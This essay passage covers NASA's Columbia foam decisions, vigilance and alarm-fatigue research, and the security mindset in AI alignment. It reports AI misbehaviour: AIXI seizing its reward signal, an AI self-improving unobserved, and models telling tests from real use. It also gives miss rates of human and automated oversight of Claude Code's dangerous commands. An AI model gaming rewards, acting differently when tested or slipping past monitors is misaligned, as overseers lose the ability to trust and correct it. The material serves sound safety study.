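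Schedule pressure can't be the whole explanation, because NASA had accepted foam loss years before anyone set this deadline. But it may explain why managers relaxed their rules further in October 2002. If they had treated the foam loss as a serious anomaly, they might have had to delay the next flight, which was due to bring home a station crew close to its 180-day limit. The board thought the deadline influenced them, but could not separate its effect from that of two decades of getting used to foam loss.

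### When engineers had to prove the danger

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 81.9 seconds later a piece of ramp foam hit its left wing. The engineers who studied the film the next day had never seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. The head of their group asked a shuttle manager to get pictures of the wing from the military.

A second group of engineers formed to work out how bad the damage was. They used a formula called Crater, which earlier engineers had tested on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated the damage in the small tests and because it ignored the tile's tougher inner layer. But they didn't know exactly where the foam had hit, and some places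 were much more vulnerable than others. They all agreed they needed pictures, and on 21 January their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, asked his managers to get them.

Linda Ham chaired the team that managed the mission. When she heard that someone had asked the military for pictures of the shuttle, she asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for them and who wanted them. None of the managers knew of a requirement, and she did not ask the group that was analysing the damage. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham was worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt experiments, and she thought nothing could be done about any damage.

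One of the group's leaders then learned that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked the engineers what this meant, most shrugged. The engineers wanted pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but they had to show it was dangerous before NASA would seek them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, rather than that it was safe to fly. The October review had made "safe" the default answer, and many of the managers who heard the engineers' concerns had taken part in that review. Taking the strike seriously would have meant admitting that they had been wrong a few months before.

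The reversal also made the earlier neglect harder to correct. Because NASA thought foam was harmless, it had never tested what ramp foam would do to the front edge of a wing, so the engineers had no data to prove the danger. Engineers had faced a similar problem the night before Challenger's launch. Those at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, but they had little data on how cold affected the O-rings because nobody had treated the question as urgent.

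The day before the request was withdrawn, Ham wrote to her boss that the October rationale "was lousy then and still is". But she was mainly concerned with whether it would hold up well enough to let the next shuttle fly on time.

The engineers didn't know that Columbia was doomed either. On 24 January they reported that their analysis, despite its uncertainties, showed no threat to the crew's safe return. Ham's team received the findings as a short spoken summary, and the official minutes didn't mention the foam strike. Three days later a group of engineers, including Rocha, agreed that there was no safety issue, although most of them still wanted pictures. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

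The board thought a rescue by Atlantis or a repair in orbit might have saved the crew. Either plan would have been difficult and risky, so pictures might not have changed the outcome. But getting the pictures would only have taken some time and interrupted a few experiments. Managers could have accepted that even if they thought serious damage was very unlikely.

### Fear comes back, then fades again

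After Challenger, fear led NASA to spend years correcting its organization. As budgets shrank, later managers undid many of the changes and cut safety staff. The changes also helped make people less afraid, because people saw how many NASA had made and took that as a reason to trust the system.

Drug companies seem to go through a similar cycle. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that a serious error draws a firm's attention to safety. As time passes, the firm turns back to developing new products, and the lessons fade until another error brings them back.

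This suggests that wariness can fade even in firms that have learned from a mistake. But a swing back to innovation is not always a failure, because a firm that stayed at its most cautious forever might harm patients by withholding useful new drugs. To judge whether the firms relaxed too much, we would need to know how dangerous their products were at the time, as well as how long ago the last error was.

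### When relaxing is reasonable

People who become less afraid after good results may be learning from them. Suppose engineers think a new rocket is equally likely to be a bad design that fails once in 25 launches or a good one that fails once in 1,000. Then it flies 50 times without failing. A bad design would do this only 13% of the time, and a good one 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the design is bad falls from 50% to 12%, and the estimated risk of the next launch falls from about 2% to 0.6%. Engineers who stayed as worried as they were at the start would be ignoring evidence and would have less attention for other hazards.

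NASA's managers had better grounds for confidence than the accident suggests. They had remained wary enough to ground the shuttles for months over problems they considered serious. A 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback had put the chance of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission, with debris responsible for roughly 40% of that risk. The physicist Richard Feynman had compared launching with known problems to Russian roulette, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this was clear only in hindsight. People at NASA saw an occasional foam strike followed by several good flights, and each decision looked reasonable by itself.

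One way to tell learning from complacency is to ask whether the record would look different if the danger were real. Fifty good launches are fairly strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 25. But if foam had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, NASA would still have had about a 32% chance of 112 flights without such a loss. The 1990 study could have provided the evidence that the flight record couldn't, but it was about tiles. Columbia's fatal damage was to a reinforced carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, which managers believed foam could not harm.

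People should also count a success as evidence of safety only if it tested the hazard under conditions like today's. If the design, the workload or the staff have changed, older successes are weaker evidence. Knowing why the successes happened also helps. NASA's engineers knew that foam came off, but they never fully understood why, so they could not say whether the next piece would be larger.

The clearest warning sign is a belief in safety that evidence can only strengthen. If a flight without a foam strike makes people less worried, a flight with one should make them more worried. But NASA took both kinds of flight as evidence that foam was safe, because the shuttles that were hit had also come home. NASA counted Atlantis among the 112 flights without dangerous damage, though the shuttle had lost a tile and was lucky to have a piece of aluminium behind it.

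## Can people stay watchful, and what do constant alarms do to them?

NASA got used to falling foam over two decades, but a person watching a screen for rare signals can start missing them within half an hour. Psychologists call this kind of watching sustained attention, or vigilance.

Chronic unease is an attitude to risk, while sustained attention is a task. A plant manager can be uneasy for a whole career without ever watching a gauge for an hour. People in attention experiments also know exactly what to look for, while a wary manager often doesn't know what the next problem will look like. The experiments therefore can't show whether someone's unease will last ten years. But many organizations act on their unease by assigning someone to watch a screen or answer alarms, and the experiments help show how far they can rely on that person.

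### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. During a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out that this curve is an average that few individuals follow closely.

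Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or eliminated it. Urging them to be especially attentive, as a company might do after a missed warning, had no effect.

Feedback still looks useful almost 80 years later. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that regular feedback reduced the decline in vigilance, by an amount that depended on the person's cognitive ability.

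### Why do people start to miss things?

Some researchers think watching for faint signals is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Others think the job is too easy, so people get bored and their minds wander. Hemmerich and colleagues describe evidence for both views. People's performance can fall faster when a task is harder, but it can also improve when a dull task becomes more varied.

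Researchers have proposed newer theories to explain both results. According to the resource-control theory, people have as much mental capacity at the end of a watch as at the start, but they gradually lose control over it, and more of it goes to their own thoughts. According to the opportunity-cost theory, people keep comparing the task, mostly unconsciously, with other things they could be thinking about, and watching a screen where nothing happens soon seems less worthwhile.

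These theories lead to different advice. If watching uses up a resource, people need rest, but if the opportunity-cost theory is right, they also need a reason to care. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) cite two recent studies in which raising people's motivation and interest reduced both their mind wandering and the decline in their performance. They see this as evidence against the idea that people simply run out of capacity, but conclude that no single theory explains the decline.

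The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in vigilance occurs mostly because people in laboratory experiments are told to watch things they don't care about. He may be partly right. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading, where a miss can be fatal, that found no loss of sensitivity over time. But they also cite studies in which people in automated cars became worse at noticing critical events, even in realistic conditions. Klein and Feltmate mention a similar decline in jumping spiders, which Hancock's explanation presumably doesn't cover.

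### Blind or just reluctant?

Researchers also disagree about what changes when a person starts to miss signals. The person may have lost sensitivity, so they are less able to tell signals from ordinary events. Or they may have adopted a stricter criterion, so they want stronger evidence before they report anything. They may also have lapses, in which they look away or think about something else.

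In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline in detection over time to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 review seemed to favour the second explanation, because sensitivity had declined in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. But people hardly ever raise false alarms in many such experiments, and this can make a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity.

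Suppose the strength of the evidence a person gets from each event averages 0 for ordinary events and 3 for real signals, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the person reports everything above 2, they catch 84% of the signals and raise a false alarm on 2.3% of ordinary events. If they later report only what is above 2.5, they catch 69% and raise a false alarm on 0.6%. They can still tell signals from ordinary events as well as before. But in a test with 100 ordinary events, their false alarms would fall from about two to one or none. A researcher could easily miss that drop, see only that the person was catching fewer signals, and conclude that they had lost sensitivity.

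Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment that tested this objection. People watched a series of words and had to report any four-legged animal. For one group, the researchers added some animals without four legs, which tempted people into more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to only the real targets and these other animals, people had still become stricter over time about what they reported but had not lost sensitivity.

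The evidence has since moved further in this direction. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a method that can separate lapses from a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. They found that people lost sensitivity, became stricter and lapsed more often. Later analyses by other researchers using this method found only the last two changes, and in 2026 McCarley, Yamani and three colleagues also reported no change in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every kind of task.

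People may adopt a stricter criterion for reporting signals partly because they often start a watch expecting too many and then learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. If it is right, clearer screens will not be enough to keep people reporting, because they can already see the signals and have correctly learned not to expect them.

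### Rare things are easy to miss

Expecting to find nothing is also a problem for airport screeners and radiologists, who can look at an image for as long as they like, unlike someone waiting for a clock hand to jump. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

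If 1% of bags contain a weapon, a screener who clears every bag without looking will be right 99% of the time. So if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, it makes sense to be reluctant to report a weapon. But if missing a bomb is 1,000 times worse than opening a harmless bag, the screener should open any bag with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that nothing was there, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices, so experience probably doesn't protect much against the effect.

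The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The researchers also got usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. But real targets are often rarer than those in experiments. In most of the experiments, 2–5% of images contained a target. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

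Caruso and colleagues also found that people became even more reluctant to report a target when they got feedback after every answer. This seems to contradict Mackworth, but the feedback here contained different information. When targets are rare, nearly all of it confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing.

Without feedback, people sometimes make the opposite mistake. In experiments where they sort items into categories, they may widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer, and count milder cases than before. This might lead a wary organization to treat trivial matters as hazards once it has dealt with the serious ones. However, people searching images for a target don't reliably show this effect.

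### Planting false threats

Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these attempts, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of images with frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

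Becker and his colleagues tried scattering the extra targets through the work instead. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained one. In one version, they mixed in another 50 images that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after they answered. The students then found more of the Ts in the original images, with hardly any extra false alarms.

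But when people had to look for both a T and an O, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that they had become better at directing their eyes towards things that looked like the planted letter, but did not inspect more of each image. An organization that plants examples of known threats can therefore expect its staff to find more of those threats, but it shouldn't assume that they will also notice unfamiliar ones.

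Many airports already do this with a system called threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners find out straight away whether they caught each one. At many airports, under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied the system at one European airport, where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the images. About 34% either had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of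 bags (8%).

Screeners might therefore learn to spot flawed images instead of weapons, but this can't explain most of their success. Even if they caught every flawed image because of its flaws, they must still have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. A more serious limitation is that projected threats come from a library of known weapons, so a high score is weak evidence that a screener would recognise a new kind of bomb.

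The results are also useless if nobody looks at them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, found that some American airports had failed to send in their results in every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the Transportation Security Administration had not analysed the data it did have for national trends. The agency also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints, and found that pass rates in one of its testing programmes had probably overstated screeners' performance. GAO reports that the agency issued new procedures for collecting the data after the audit.

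*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets did not make breast screening more sensitive than having two people read each image, a simpler measure that many screening programmes already use.

### When the alarm never stops

Nurses in intensive care have the opposite problem to Mackworth's watchers, because they get too many signals. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, or one every four to ten minutes. It also cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of the alarms from patient monitors were false. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a lot of work, because someone has to find out what was really happening to the patient. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored all the monitor data from 461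 adults in intensive care so that nurse scientists could later judge whether 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms were real.

Some alarms are false, set off when the patient moves or a nurse adjusts something. Others are correct but useless, because the change they detect needs no response. According to *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, only 5–13% of alarms lead to any clinical action, yet responding to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time. A nurse who checks every alarm therefore checks about 8 to 20 for each one that leads to action.

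Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after hearing many that did not matter. In a study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and his colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital. The more useless alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Workload may explain some of the delay, since a nurse whose patients set off many alarms is probably also busier.

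*Nurse Competence on Physiologic Monitors Use* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, attributed most such deaths to alarm fatigue. From 2014, it required hospitals to identify their most important alarms and then set policies for managing them. Setting priorities is better than telling nurses to take every alarm seriously, because a nurse who hears hundreds of alarms per shift doesn't have time.

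### Do people stop listening to false warnings?

People often call this the "cry wolf" effect, and it seems to be weaker outside hospitals. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of recent warnings had been false alarms, as we would expect if residents had stopped heeding them.

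But in 2019 Lim, Liu and Egnoto reported surveys of people in the southeastern United States that did not fit this explanation. The share of warnings in a person's county that were false alarms did not predict whether they would take shelter. Most people had little idea what that share was and overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Surveys are weaker evidence than deaths in one respect, because people may exaggerate how sensibly they would behave. Still, false alarms are unlikely to make people cynical if they don't notice them.

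Differences between tornado warnings and hospital alarms could explain the weaker effect. A household gets only a few warnings a year, sheltering takes little time, and ignoring a real warning could kill the whole family. A nurse may get more alarms in a morning than that household gets warnings in a decade, and has other patients waiting. If these differences do explain the weaker effect, an organization should worry less about an occasional false alarm than about a steady stream of them.

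### A good detector with mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce a stream of mostly false alarms if it looks for something very rare. Suppose an AI company handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and something seriously dangerous happens in 10 of them. An automated detector catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The detector will catch 9 of the 10 dangerous sessions. It will also flag 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the reviews take about 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for at least ten people.

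| Detector | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share that are real | Hours of review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 84 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 |

Catching more of the dangerous sessions barely changes the reviewers' work, while wrongly flagging fewer harmless ones changes it enormously.

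The reviewers are also likely to miss some of the real alarms, because they are looking for something that turns up less than 1% of the time. If they miss 30%, as people did in Wolfe's experiment when targets were about that rare, they will recognise only about 6 of the 9. The company would then notice only 63% of dangerous sessions, even though its detector catches 90%.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real dangers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that the AI company Anthropic built to block dangerous actions by Claude Code, its agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter flagged. Together they wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, compared with 8.5% for the filter alone. But in a small test with 52 real cases, they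 missed 17% of dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less than they should, which researchers call automation complacency. The registrar in Nottingham made a similar mistake when he trusted that the hospital's safeguards could not all have failed. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several flight tasks at once in a simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People noticed far fewer of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they noticed most of the failures. Complacency may therefore be partly a decision about where to direct attention, with busy people giving less of it to a machine they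 have come to trust.

Many people now supervise AI agents this way. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. When Anthropic introduced the detector, it reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites the 93% figure as evidence that human approval is not a meaningful safety check.

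A high approval rate can't show this by itself. If 99 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they still read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a single command.

Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. It had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session about 17% refused, but after 50 or more requests only about 5% did.

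Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing permission requests with the automated detector, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to look bad. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer whose company's data is at risk might read more carefully. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, because testers who approved everything quickly from the start may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Still, even 17% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

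The detector blocked 89% of the same commands. It allowed 116, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the detector's, the testers would have refused about 16. This suggests that the commands the detector misses are also harder for people to recognise, so having a person check what the detector allows adds less protection than the two separate rates imply.

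Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the detector. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relied on an AI model for grading.

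Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. About a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. The automated detector is clearly an improvement for these users, but Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

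People who approve fewer requests aren't necessarily less attentive. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Digital Watch's summary of another Anthropic study, reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. They may have stopped checking routine commands and focused on the work where they expected trouble. That is probably a better use of their attention than clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day, as long as they are right about where trouble will occur.

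## How does the security mindset in AI alignment compare with chronic unease?

Users who check only part of an AI agent's work have to guess where it will go wrong. If its mistakes are accidents, they can learn from experience where to look. But if some process is searching for the places nobody checks, experience may mislead them. People in computer security deal with this problem all the time, and some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have borrowed their security mindset. This is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and of designing it to rely on few assumptions.

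### Thinking like a thief

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized the idea with a short essay, *The Security Mindset* (2008). He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held a card instead of ants, to be filled in with an address so that the company could post some. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anybody he named. When he learned about SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

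Schneier argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He suspected that thinking like a security person is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, but he was following a University of Washington course that tried to teach it. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and she worked out how a thief could do the same.

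Several readers objected in comments below the essay that good engineers think about failure too. One of them, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly consider failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security people consider an attacker who studies the building and picks its weakest point. Cahalan added that natural failures are often far more likely, so in practice the engineer's advice may be more useful.

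Most of the accidents in Reason's work did not involve an adversary looking for weak points. The same is true of the Columbia accident, in which foam hit the shuttle's wing by chance.

### Ordinary paranoia

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned about advanced AI, developed the idea in two fictional dialogues in 2017. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional, Coral, explains her work to a philanthropist, Amber.

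Coral begins with faults too rare to appear by chance. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input then has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of causing a fault, so the program could process a billion random inputs every second until the end of the universe without one. But someone who understands the program may be able to find one of the bad inputs on purpose.

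This limits what anyone can learn from a clean record. By the 3/*n* rule, a billion random inputs without a fault would show that random inputs cause faults less than about three times in a billion, but they would show almost nothing about whether someone deliberately looking for a fault could find one.

Coral adds that she worries less about an enemy than about optimization, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes and so pushes a system into states its designers never imagined. A human attacker does this, but so might an AI searching for the best way to reach a goal.

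Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into an easier skill and a harder one. The easier skill, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks and adding a defence against each. For example, a programmer who worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. If they worry that someone will find the key, they can encrypt that too and hide a second key.

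Suppose a programmer hides seven keys, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. If these chances were independent, the attacker would get all seven only once in 10 million attempts. But if there is also a 1% chance of a bug that lets the attacker read the whole disk, the risk is at least 1%, and an eighth key won't lower that minimum. The extra key may even increase the risk, because the code that hides it could contain such a bug.

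Someone with the harder skill tries to avoid storing the passwords at all. The computer can instead store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to calculate but extremely hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file doesn't get anything they can type in, so the designer no longer needs to assume that nobody can read the disk.

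Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash turns out to be weak. But she wants the main defence to rest on a short argument with few assumptions, and she distrusts a series of weak ones. If an amateur applies twenty homemade codes one after another, she expects an intern at the US National Security Agency to break them all in an afternoon.

This view of defences in depth differs from Reason's. His layers work well because their holes rarely line up by chance, but an intelligent attacker looks for the one route through every layer.

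### Writing the assumptions down

To learn the harder skill, Coral suggests that people write down why they believe a system is safe, using only neutral facts, though she doubts this exercise will work. "Nobody can guess the password" is not good enough, because it is just a claim that the attacker will fail. Two better statements are that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (roughly, 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities to search) and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

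There are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible passwords, so a trillion guesses have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given one. Coral then breaks the trillion-guess limit into smaller claims: the system accepts at most one guess per second on each connection, the attacker gives up within a month, and they use fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so these claims allow roughly 780 billion guesses, which is under a trillion.

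A colleague can now challenge each claim separately. For example, the limit of one guess per second applies only to the login page, so a thief who has copied the file of password hashes can avoid it by testing guesses on their own computers. The argument missed this attack even though it looked complete.

### From passwords to AI

Yudkowsky himself was interested in AI that might become more capable than people. He describes telling someone that an AI should not be able to improve itself too far overnight, while nobody is watching. The other person thought such fast improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that programmers should not have to guess. They can have the system measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a person approves more. He also prefers a system that waits for an operator's approval to one that continues unless the operator stops it in time.

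If a system waits for permission before acting, its operator doesn't have to be fast but still has to pay attention. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code did wait for permission, but the testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from a website that explained ideas about alignment, gives more reasons to compare AI with computer security. Engineers building a bridge need to find one design that stands up, but engineers securing a computer need a design that survives every attack their opponents can think of, which is harder to achieve and confirm. The page therefore recommends that alignment researchers assume their next idea is flawed and try to break it themselves.

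Its central example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, imagined that people could train it by rewarding it for good behaviour. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, noticed that it could get even more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would then be doing exactly what its definition requires, not malfunctioning.

The page also advises treating exotic failures as serious bugs. If a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, NASA's engineers would fix it even though that won't happen during the mission, because the fault proves the software doesn't work as they thought. Similarly, if an AI would harm people once it had unlimited power, its designers have built the wrong AI, even if it has little power today.

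One of the linked pages, "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", describes a problem much closer to Reason's. An AI may work well enough that people become less careful even though it still has bugs, like a robotic car that nearly always steers perfectly but sometimes drives off a cliff.

The last piece of advice, that people should try not to face a superhuman opponent at all, has no close equivalent in computer security. Keeping the AI in a secure bunker may be a sensible backup, but the first defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone.

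### Who needs to be wary, and when

Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about organizations. Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. She worries that people will trick the drones into handing over money. The head of the company, Mr Topaz, replies that of course nobody will program the drones to give money to just anyone, and that he plans to think about security once he has a prototype.

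Amber wants to send in an adviser. Coral thinks this is hopeless, because the adviser would have to win an argument every time safety was inconvenient. She would want three experienced security people working full-time with real authority, one of them a co-founder. She also says a secure version of such a product takes at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less.

Mr Topaz does worry that a competitor will build the drones first and misuse them. Coral considers this a completely different kind of worry from the fear that one's own product will behave unexpectedly, which far fewer people have.

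The table compares this disposition with chronic unease.

| | Chronic unease | Security mindset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of danger | Errors and latent conditions that combine by accident | A process that searches for weaknesses, such as an attacker or an AI pursuing a goal |
| Who holds it | Ideally everyone, from managers to front-line staff | Above all, people with the skill and authority to change the design |
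| When it acts | Mostly in operation | Mostly in design |
| What sustains it | Data about incidents, near misses and the state of the defences | An argument for why the system is safe, which people keep trying to break |
| How it fails | It fades in quiet periods, wears people out or gives way to alarm fatigue | The argument has a false assumption, or people defend against threats that are not real |

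The security mindset and chronic unease overlap most in how people treat small anomalies. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, responded to Schneier's essay by adding that security people dislike even failures that seem harmless. For example, companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

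Foam fell from the space shuttle's fuel tank for twenty years, and both a wary NASA manager and a security professional would have objected. The manager might have said that the next piece could be bigger, while the security professional would have said that the design didn't allow any foam loss, so every loss showed that NASA didn't understand the tank. Pointing to past safe landings would have been a weaker reply to the second objection.

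The security mindset may also help with accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where no part failed. Someone who wrote down the assumptions behind the landing software might have asked whether a signal from the legs always means the lander is on the ground.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommend both dispositions to organizations that develop AI. They want staff to have a questioning attitude, continually challenging current conditions to find discrepancies, and think this might have prevented Chernobyl. They also want a security mindset, which they say goes further because it involves taking an attacker's perspective and considering the worst case instead of the average one. They praise high-reliability organizations but call their practices "not a panacea" for AI, and warn that people can stop reacting to safety concerns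 that come up too often.

This warning matters more if a company adopts both chronic unease and the security mindset. Staff who report every anomaly and also imagine what an attacker could do with it will produce far more concerns than anyone can investigate. Coral would prefer to change the design to remove a whole class of concerns rather than fix each one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, suggests giving particular people the job of questioning safety claims, finding unsupported assumptions and tracing plausible paths to failure. The company then wouldn't have to rely on a founder who happens to have a talent for the security mindset.

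### When the data can't be trusted

Reason's remedy for complacency was better data, so that people would be wary of the right things. He knew that people sometimes hide the truth, and much of his advice is about making it safe for them to report mistakes. But he could assume that equipment behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected, so that a leaking pipe would still leak during an inspection.

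An AI model might do something like this if it can tell when people are testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The scores mean that, given one randomly chosen transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

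Li and colleagues measured what the models could do when asked. A model that can recognise tests might never think about whether it is in one, or might think about it and behave the same anyway. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that a model may be good at spotting tests but poor at using that knowledge or keeping it under control.

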